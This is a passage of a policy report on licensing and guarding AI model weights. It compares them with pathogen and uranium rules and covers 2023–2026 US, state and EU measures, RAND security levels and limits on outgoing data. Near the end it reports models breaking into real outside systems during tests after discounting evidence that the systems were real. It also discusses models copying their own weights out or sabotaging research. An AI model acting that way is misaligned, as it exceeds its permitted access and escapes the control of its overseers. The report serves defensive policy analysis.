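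The number of registered organizations fell from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024, and approved transfers fell by half, from 463 to 231. Some holders may have decided that the work was no longer worth the trouble. That can improve security, since it leaves fewer laboratories to guard. But laboratories that give up their collections can also destroy useful material. Iowa State University sterilized its old anthrax collection in October 2001, and investigators later regretted losing strains that might have helped them trace the anthrax letters. Registration can also be slow. One of the seven new registrations that officials approved in 2024 had been pending since 2019.

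### Who pays for an outbreak

The select agent rules require a laboratory to have security, biosafety and incident response plans, but not insurance or other proof that it could pay compensation for harm. Congress has not created a compensation fund for victims of a laboratory outbreak or capped a laboratory's liability, so ordinary negligence law applies, with special rules for suing the government.

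That law can cover a failure to prevent theft. The widow of Robert Stevens, the first person to die from the anthrax letters, sued the United States and a private research contractor for failing to secure the bacteria. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty of reasonable care to keep it from being stolen and spread. The government settled with the family for $2.5 million in 2011. The attack cost more than $5 billion, and most of those losses fell on people and businesses with little prospect of recovering them.

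The limits of liability were clearer after the Pirbright outbreak, when farmers whose animals never caught the disease lost money because the government had banned the movement of livestock. In 2009 an English court rejected their claim because the law of negligence seldom compensates purely financial losses. An outbreak of human disease could cause similar losses for every business in a city. Genetic sequencing may help victims trace an infection to one laboratory, while radiation victims usually can't trace a cancer to its source. But a defendant can still argue that the microbe came from nature.

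A university or small company could go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage from a serious epidemic. Liability beyond that point would do little more to deter it, and the victims would depend on whatever relief the government chose to give. Congress settled in advance part of how victims of a nuclear accident would be compensated, but it has left nearly all of that question open for pathogens.

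### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Rules published in the Federal Register (2024) shortened the list in January 2025, removing African horse sickness virus and three species of *Brucella*, which had been the agents most often registered with CDC. CDC also moved Nipah virus, which kills a large share of the people it infects, into Tier 1. Registrations will probably fall as laboratories that held only *Brucella* leave the program, so a lower total for 2025 would be poor evidence that the field is shrinking.

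The larger change came in July 2026, when the Trump administration announced an end to federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful, more contagious or able to infect new hosts. A government board will review proposals that might meet this definition, and scientists must keep checking their own projects against it. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

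The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories were so broad that the policy would hinder the response to future outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared that the policy's vague wording would cause confusion. Moving away from a list does make rules harder to apply. A laboratory can check whether it holds plague, but it has to predict whether an experiment will make a virus more contagious, and the experiment may be the only way to find out.

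In August 2026 the National Institutes of Health proposed extending its biosafety guidelines, which had centered on genetically engineered material, to all biological hazards. The draft, in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would also reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

The July policy applies only to research with federal support, so a company that used its own money to make an unlisted virus more contagious could fall outside both the policy and the select agent rules. An interagency group is to consider measures for privately funded work.

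## From proposals to license AI developers to government review without a license, 2023 to 2026

A company needs a federal license to hold weapons-grade uranium and a certificate to hold plague bacteria. No American law has required permission to hold the weights of an AI model, although senators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed licensing since 2023. In 2026 the Trump administration began reviewing the most capable models before their release. It calls the review voluntary, but it has also used export controls to make one company withdraw its models. Critics now call the system licensing without a law.

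### The proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw licenses. The same month, Microsoft proposed licenses for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them. In July, Anderljung and colleagues listed licensing among the ways to enforce safety standards. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, outlined a law under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models and could audit applicants, but Congress did not pass such a law.

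How well a license protects a model's weights depends heavily on whether the developer needs it to train the model or only to release it. If the license covers only release, the regulator can test the finished model, but by then the weights have existed for weeks or months and a thief may already have copied them. A license to train can require secure computers from the start, but the regulator has to decide who needs a license before anybody knows what the model will be able to do. Such proposals therefore tend to rely on the amount of computing used in training.

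A license to hold the weights would be the closest equivalent to a uranium license. It would last until the developer deleted or published the weights, and the regulator could tighten its terms if tests showed the model was more dangerous than expected. The proposals of 2023 mostly concerned training and release instead.

Opponents suspected that the large companies wanted protection from competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that exaggerated fears would lead to rules that open-source developers could not meet. Industry support for licensing also faded. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

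### Registers, company rules, contracts and state ownership

A register is less demanding than a license because developers only have to tell the government what they have. In July 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a national register of large models, with the details kept confidential. That October, President Biden issued an executive order that went partway toward a register. It required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report who owned and possessed the weights and how they protected them. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

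A register modeled on the select agent program would go further. It would name every organization with a copy and every person with access. Officials would inspect the site before issuing a certificate and approve each transfer in advance. This suits weights better than the accounting used at a uranium plant, because the regulator tracks holders rather than quantities. As with pathogens, officials could not tell from the register whether an approved person had made an extra copy.

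In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the company instead of the model, with rules that apply once a developer spends more than a certain amount on AI research and development. A company may train many models in a year and keep their weights on the same network, so security depends largely on the company. The NRC's facility clearance similarly examines a firm's owners and managers as well as its uranium.

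The government could also write security terms into its contracts, as the Navy does, but these would bind only companies that want its business. State ownership is the most extreme option. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the government would eventually take charge of the most advanced AI work. A congressional commission on China that year recommended a program like the Manhattan Project, but it wanted to fund private companies through long contracts. Its plan was closer to how the Navy buys reactors than to nationalization.

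### What RAND learned from other industries

Mitch and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of these options. They interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025, and studied the security rules of other American industries. They report seven cases but list eight: high-risk chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power stations, health records, payment cards, cloud services for federal agencies, and two sets of rules for government contractors with sensitive information.

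The cases are most instructive where the rules failed, which usually happened because one of the study's four elements (capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement) was weak:

- **Electricity.** An industry group ran voluntary standards for years, and some companies did not fully follow them. After the largest blackout in the grid's history, in 2003, Congress made the standards enforceable.
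- **Health records.** The number of federal investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose substantially.
- **Cloud services.** Approval took so long that some agencies used services without it.
- **Payment cards.** Some of the scanning tools that check companies' defenses missed known weaknesses, so companies received certificates they did not deserve.
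- **Chemical plants.** The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and its authority to enforce the rules expired in 2023.

The list omits the two closest precedents for model weights, the select agent program and the licensing of plants that hold weapons-grade uranium. Its nuclear case covers power stations instead.

From this material, the researchers designed three regimes for AI security and added a fourth option that relies on cooperation.

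| Option | Who must take part | How officials or auditors check | Main sanction | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards under a new law | Every developer of high-risk models | Inspections and test attacks by government experts | Fines and suspension of operations | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Outside auditors and regular scans | Loss of approval | Medium | Medium |
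| Industry certification | Developers that join | Outside auditors and regular scans | Public loss of the certificate | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | No common checks | None | Low | Low |

The last two columns give the researchers' judgments, not measurements. The researchers conceded that they could not establish which regime works best, because there was too little public data on how secure the regulated companies were. They had also spoken to relatively few current employees of AI companies, and some federal officials had been reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

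The ranking is plausible, since a law covers companies that would not join a voluntary scheme. But a mandatory regime would deserve its "high" rating only if the new agency could hire enough experts, and the health records case gives some reason to doubt that it could.

### An export license for weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it limited exports of advanced chips, but it also contained the first US license requirement aimed at closed model weights. A company would have needed a license to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. A common approximation shows how large such a model is:

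training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶

A model with a trillion weights would therefore reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 trillion words. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because controlling them would achieve little when anyone could download a better one.

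The requirement applied to transferring weights, not to possessing them. A developer could have trained a model in California and stored the weights there without a license, however badly it guarded them, as long as it never sent them abroad.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It said that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. The regulations remained in place until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, formally repealed them in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau confirmed that the rule "has never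 been enforced".

The November rule concentrates on computing power instead of setting up a worldwide system. It requires a license to export advanced chips to foreign data centers that will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It also requires a license for chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, had named targeted controls on Southeast Asia as one possible replacement.

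Chips are much easier to license than weights because a seller has to ship them and an inspector can count them. Chip controls can make it harder for a foreign company to train its own model or run a stolen one on a large scale, but they do not make the weights harder to steal.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Most of the order concerns defending government networks and critical infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks, but Section 3 deals with the models themselves.

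Section 3(a) gave the Departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects classified networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The test measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition. The threshold may also be secret, unlike the five-kilogram threshold for the strictest uranium rules, which is public.

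Under section 3(b), the departments had to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

1. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on is covered.
2. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".
3. They can work with the government to choose those partners, which receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

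The 30 days run before the release to partners, so the public may wait considerably longer, as the law firm Fenwick pointed out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days.

The order requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property when a developer gives the government access, and precautions against dishonest insiders. It does not specify whether access means using the model on the developer's computers or receiving a copy of the weights. A copy would give thieves a second target. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly noted that sensitive details of models could accumulate in federal systems.

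Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. According to Just Security, a legal affairs site, the administration had little choice but to include section 3(c), because the order cites no statute that would support a permit system and courts would quickly block one without such support. Even a system that Congress had approved might face free-speech objections.

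The order gives officials a chance to examine what a model can do, but sets no standard for how its developer must guard the weights. In a separate memorandum of 5 June, the president told the defense and intelligence agencies to help industry improve the security of data centers and advanced AI. That help could include shared intelligence, joint testing and technical support. The memorandum is close to RAND's fourth option, and it imposes no duty on companies either.

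### What happened when models were ready for release

Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public. The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Under export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company shut off both models for all its customers to make sure it complied. The government thus already had a way to stop a model's release, even though it had just disclaimed any power under the new order to require a license.

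OpenAI followed on 26 June, releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. Altman publicly called this "bad news". On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch.

Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that by mid-July Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of organizations that received their most capable cybersecurity models. The companies had previously drawn up the lists themselves. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. OpenAI's own statement is good evidence that the government asked it to limit a release, but the evidence for a government veto over individual partners is weaker.

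The departments finished the framework on 1 August. They showed it to selected companies but did not publish it. It reportedly exempts open-weight models made by US companies (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). In mid-October it was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

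If the reports are right, the exemption is hard to justify on security grounds. A company that keeps its weights closed can withdraw a dangerous model, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The administration may have judged that American open-weight models were not yet capable enough to matter, or it may have wanted them to compete with Chinese ones. The first reason would no longer hold once an American company published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos.

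### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 the president signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord originally set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on a schedule with the president's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the schedule as follows.

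| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check whether it is keeping its promises |

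A company could meet the first three deadlines with a few appointments and an announcement. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and it is also unclear how much they will be able to see. The companies set the minimum standards themselves. Nothing on the schedule deals specifically with protecting weights. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the accord carries no penalty for missing a date.

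The steps are also in an odd order, because each company is to hire its auditor a month before it has to have standards that the auditor could check. AEC inspectors had a similar difficulty at NUMEC, where they surveyed the plant's accounts for years without a specific standard to enforce.

Still, the public can check compliance with the schedule, but not with the unpublished framework. If one of the six has no auditor in January, reporters and investors can ask why.

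### How the review differs from a license

A license binds the regulator as well as the company. The NRC's rules for the private uranium plants place obligations on both that the 2026 arrangements for AI lack.

| | License for a uranium plant | Review under the order and the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to take part | Holding the uranium without a license is a crime | None |
| Standards | Published, except for details such as the size of the attacking force | A classified test, an unpublished framework and the companies' own standards |
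| Right of entry | An inspector with an office in the plant and "immediate unfettered access" | Access to the model for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and revocation | None in the order or the accord |
| Appeal | A hearing, and then the courts | None in the order |

The companies still had a strong reason to cooperate after June, because the government had shown that it could use export controls against a model it considered dangerous. Suppose that a developer loses the same revenue for each day its model is off the market, and cares about nothing else. It does better to accept a delay if:

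days of delay < added chance of a ban if it refuses × length of the ban in days

If the review causes a 30-day delay and a ban would last 100 days, the developer should cooperate when refusing would raise the chance of a ban by more than 30 percentage points. Before 12 June, most companies would probably have put the chance of a ban close to zero. Whether the review is voluntary in practice therefore depends mainly on how companies expect the government to use its other powers.

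Those powers come with weak safeguards because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the law companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court. A developer would have to rely on narrower grounds, such as a constitutional claim.

Control over a model's release is also a poor substitute for control over custody of its weights. The government has been able to delay a launch and influence the list of customers, but neither step protects the weights on the developer's own computers. A foreign intelligence service could steal them during the 30-day review as easily as before it.

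### The case for voluntary terms

The administration's main argument, stated in the order itself, is that American companies lead in AI because the government has refused to burden them with regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president argued at the accord's launch for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Mitch and colleagues also took the drawbacks of regulation seriously. Strict security rules can favor rich companies over small ones and slow American developers while Chinese competitors face no similar limits.

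Voluntary terms were also quick to arrange. The departments designed the framework within two months, whereas Congress had considered licensing since 2023 without acting. A flexible arrangement is easier to revise when a new model has unexpected abilities. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a developer could use a published test of hacking ability to train its model to score below the threshold. The test might also reveal which methods of attack the NSA considers most dangerous.

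These arguments support a voluntary test better than they support what happened in June. If unpredictable regulation deters investment, a sudden order that makes a company shut off its main products should deter it especially strongly. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical risk firm Stratfor, warned that the limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation for what he called an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (quoted in PYMNTS).

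### Secret rules and the companies that have read them

In September more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. They objected that the administration had previewed it with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). A company that has read the framework can design its tests and schedule its launch around the requirements, while competitors that haven't may learn of a requirement only when an official calls.

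This is close to what LeCun and Ng feared in 2023, although here the advantage comes from secrecy rather than the cost of compliance. If the reports are accurate, the exemption for American open-weight models weakens this criticism, because many of the excluded developers would have nothing to comply with. The criticism remains strong in the case of a small company that wants to sell access to a closed model. Such a company would also struggle to plan for the exemption while the government does not publish its terms.

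The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues more broadly that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may use it. An administration could, for example, give one political party's national committee early access before an election and refuse it to the other. The center is a left-leaning think tank that often opposes the administration, and Adam Conner wrote both this analysis and its October article on open questions. But the center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to define that power and to require disclosure and court review.

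The charge of de facto licensing is largely right about releases. OpenAI held back a product at the government's request and launched it widely after the government agreed, much as it would have done under a permit system. But the government does not have the control over AI developers that the NRC has over uranium plants, because no license is required to possess model weights and no agency has a right to inspect how companies store them.

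Other critics accept the review but would divide the work differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. These centers do not depend on money from AI developers, and many already have secure facilities and staff who work with the agencies involved. Naval Reactors also sets standards and decides whether they are met, but the NSA has less to lose from a mistake than the Navy does.

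The Congressional Research Service identifies a more practical weakness in the order, its lack of new funding. The order also leaves open which organizations will do the technical work. Because a review can last at most 30 days, experts need to be ready when the model arrives.

### State and European rules on securing weights

California and the European Union have published rules that directly address model weights. The main requirements of California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. But a developer must report a theft of weights only if it leads to death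 or injury, whereas a laboratory that loses a vial of anthrax must report the loss immediately, whether or not anyone falls ill.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. As amended, it takes effect in January 2027. It also relies on developers' own written plans, but gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a general security standard. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice describes in more detail how to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose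 fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer must notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold but does not need permission to train the model or keep the weights.

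## Whether model weights can be owned, counted and classified like fissile material

California and the European Union now expect the largest developers to protect their weights, but officials would still need a way to tell whether a developer had lost any. A material balance like the one that revealed the NUMEC shortage would not help, because copying weights leaves the original in place. If a developer keeps three authorized copies of a model and an intruder makes a fourth, an auditor will still find all three intact and record no loss.

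### Getting a terabyte out of the building

The size of the file helps the defender, because the thief has to move it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send it depends on the speed of the connection:

transfer time = number of bits ÷ bits per second

- at 1 gigabit per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours;
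- at 1 megabit per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

A developer can protect its weights by physically limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Unlike an alarm, the limit slows a theft even if nobody has noticed it. The delay also makes detection more likely, because a security team could easily miss a transfer that lasts two hours but has a fair chance of noticing one that lasts three months.

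The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Much of the disagreement probably depends on what the model is for. To make stealing a terabyte take a year, a developer would have to hold outgoing data to about 0.25 megabits per second, or 2.7 gigabytes a day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies running models for customers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day. That limit would make a popular public service unworkable, but it might suit a model that only the company's own researchers use.

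For a public model, the developer can check whether the answers contain hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues estimated that such checks could slow the covert theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days.

### Copies, logs and keys

A developer can also keep a register of every authorized copy, with its location and the person responsible for it. This makes the weights easier to guard, since a forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine is as useful to a thief as the main one. But an illicit copy wouldn't appear in the register, and an inspector would find it only by searching the right place.

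Access logs record which people and programs have used the weights. Like the entry records of a pathogen laboratory, they mainly help investigators after a theft. They are of little use if an intruder can edit them, so RAND recommended protecting the logs in hardware at its higher security levels.

Encryption tied to hardware comes closest to making weights scarce again. The developer encrypts the file, and only certain chips hold the key. Someone who copies the encrypted file can't use it without that key. If the chips never release it, the developer can guard the chips instead of the file, and an inspector can count them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this approach, called confidential computing, was the right next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready to run commercial models.

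In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, combined these measures in a draft standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would keep the weights in isolated "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Hardware would limit the data leaving an enclave, and any larger transfer would have to travel on encrypted physical media. An inspector could visit such a building, and guards could escort the shipment, much as they do with uranium. Developers might no longer be able to train one model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question. They also found that current AI chips fall short, because chip makers do not design commercial products to withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to develop.

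### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted measures like these into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Tracking of copies across the company's network |
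| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, and access only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND's levels resemble the NRC's design basis threat, since both start from an attacker and work back to the defenses. But the NRC orders licensees to defeat the attacker it describes, while RAND left each company to decide which level it needs. RAND's experts also agreed less as the levels rose. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected it to require help from national security agencies.

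It is hard to establish which security level the leading companies have reached. In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that none of them met SL3. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force noted that the companies' actual levels were not public and that she could only estimate them. The task force's March 2026 draft is meant to give companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which suggests that none had reached it yet. Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but that does not commit their employers to anything.

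Anthropic uses its own scale. According to AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks companies' safety practices, Anthropic says it has put its "ASL-3" standard into effect, which is supposed to make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's 2025 definition of the standard did not cover state hacking programs that specifically target the company. The standard seems closest to SL3, but outsiders cannot confirm this from what Anthropic has published.

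Google DeepMind refers to RAND's levels directly, but only as recommendations. For a model that could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, it recommends security "generally aligned" with SL2. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes this wording as vague, and Google DeepMind explains that it means RAND's goals rather than the specific measures. An auditor would therefore have little to check. The company reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model lack the skill to steal it. This overlooks that a more skilled thief could steal the weights and sell or publish them.

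Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that could automate much of AI research, but says this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". The condition makes sense because protecting one company's model achieves little if a similar model is stolen from a rival. The need for collective action is also a good argument for a legal requirement, since no company can bind its competitors.

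### Rivals, imitations and open models

Even if a leading company secured its weights perfectly, a rival with enough chips and data could train a similar model, and would do so faster if it learned the company's methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that those methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that some can leak in a brief conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it, which would slow research that depends on sharing ideas.

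A rival can also imitate a model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. RAND listed it among the ways to steal a model. An AI company's ordinary product can therefore help a customer build a competitor, whereas nobody can make uranium out of the electricity from a nuclear power station. The imitation is usually imperfect, and the imitator still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from. Distillation is difficult to prevent because the developer has to distinguish customers who want the answers from competitors who want to copy the model.

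In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The dispute grew in July over Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi, and the US government turned to its strongest trade and sanctions tools. But Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that, by the government's own account, the misconduct was chip smuggling and fraudulent access to models, not the release of open weights.

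That distinction matters for any licensing scheme because a rule against fraudulent accounts punishes one way of getting a model, while a ban on open weights would also cover developers who trained theirs honestly. American companies disagree about where to draw the line. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while seeking to prohibit everything that makes open models good. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and would benefit from weaker open competitors, but their complaints about fraud may still be valid.

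In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about three months on average. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind. These comparisons mostly concern general ability, so the lag in a particular dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems, could be longer or shorter.

### How long a license protects anything

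Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. If someone did steal uranium from NUMEC in the 1960s, it would still work in a weapon today. The advantage from stealing a model disappears once anyone can download an equally capable one. For a thief who cannot otherwise get such a model, the useful period is roughly:

head start = lag of open models − age of the model at the theft − time needed to copy it

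Suppose that open models are 180 days behind, and that the thief starts copying on the day training ends. At 1 gigabit per second, the thief gains almost the full 180-day lead over open models. At 1 megabit per second, copying takes 93 days and leaves a lead of 87 days. If the thief starts 120 days after training ends, the faster connection leaves a lead of 60 days and the slower one leaves none. A limit on outgoing data can therefore delay a stolen copy until it is no longer worth much, even if it doesn't prevent the theft.

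A license on one copy would thus protect the public for months rather than decades. Those months can still be valuable. If a model is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, companies can use the time to repair them before criminals have anything similar. The time may become more valuable as AI does more of the research that produces the next AI. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft mainly for a company approaching that point. A state that stole a model capable of such research could use it to improve its own models, so its advantage might last after open models caught up with the stolen version.

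For these reasons, a license would work better if it covered whatever models a company holds instead of naming one model. The regulator could also lift the strictest terms once an equally capable open model appeared, similar to an exemption in the Biden administration's export rule for weights.

The exemption would make sense for security, but it would let one company, perhaps in another country, end everyone else's obligations by publishing its weights. The NRC has never had to deal with an equivalent case, in which someone makes highly enriched uranium freely available to the public.

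### An asset that can act

Security at a uranium plant has to stop people from moving the uranium, which cannot move itself, but a model connected to software tools can act on its own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

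Nobody stole any weights in these four cases. A complete register would have shown every copy in its proper place, and encryption would have made no difference, because the models were running on authorized computers. Custody rules would have to restrict a model's own access to other systems, as well as people's access to the model. Pathogen laboratories are a closer comparison than uranium plants, since their barriers must prevent both theft and escape. Unlike a virus, however, a model with a task to complete may look for a way around a barrier, and the models that most need guarding may be among the best at finding weaknesses in computer systems.

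A model could also, in principle, copy its own weights to an outside computer, although that did not happen in these cases. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a distinct kind of insider threat. Their first draft contains no measures specifically against it, but they expect defenses against foreign states to help. For example, the limit on outgoing data slows a transfer whether a person or a model started it.

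### Are weights speech?

Unlike uranium, model weights are information, so a developer could challenge a license as a restriction on speech under the First Amendment. The closest precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. The State Department treated encryption software as a weapon and refused him permission to share the program or a paper about it. Bernstein sued, and the district court held that both were protected speech, according to an article on the legal affairs site Lawfare. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished source code, which people can read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The case ended without a binding ruling.

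Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not the weights. The argument is fairly strong, because no researcher can read a trillion numbers and learn what the developer wanted to express. Another Lawfare article argues instead that language models are themselves models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to protection as "pure speech". A court that agreed with this second view would apply strict scrutiny, so the government would need a compelling reason for a restriction and would have to tailor it narrowly.

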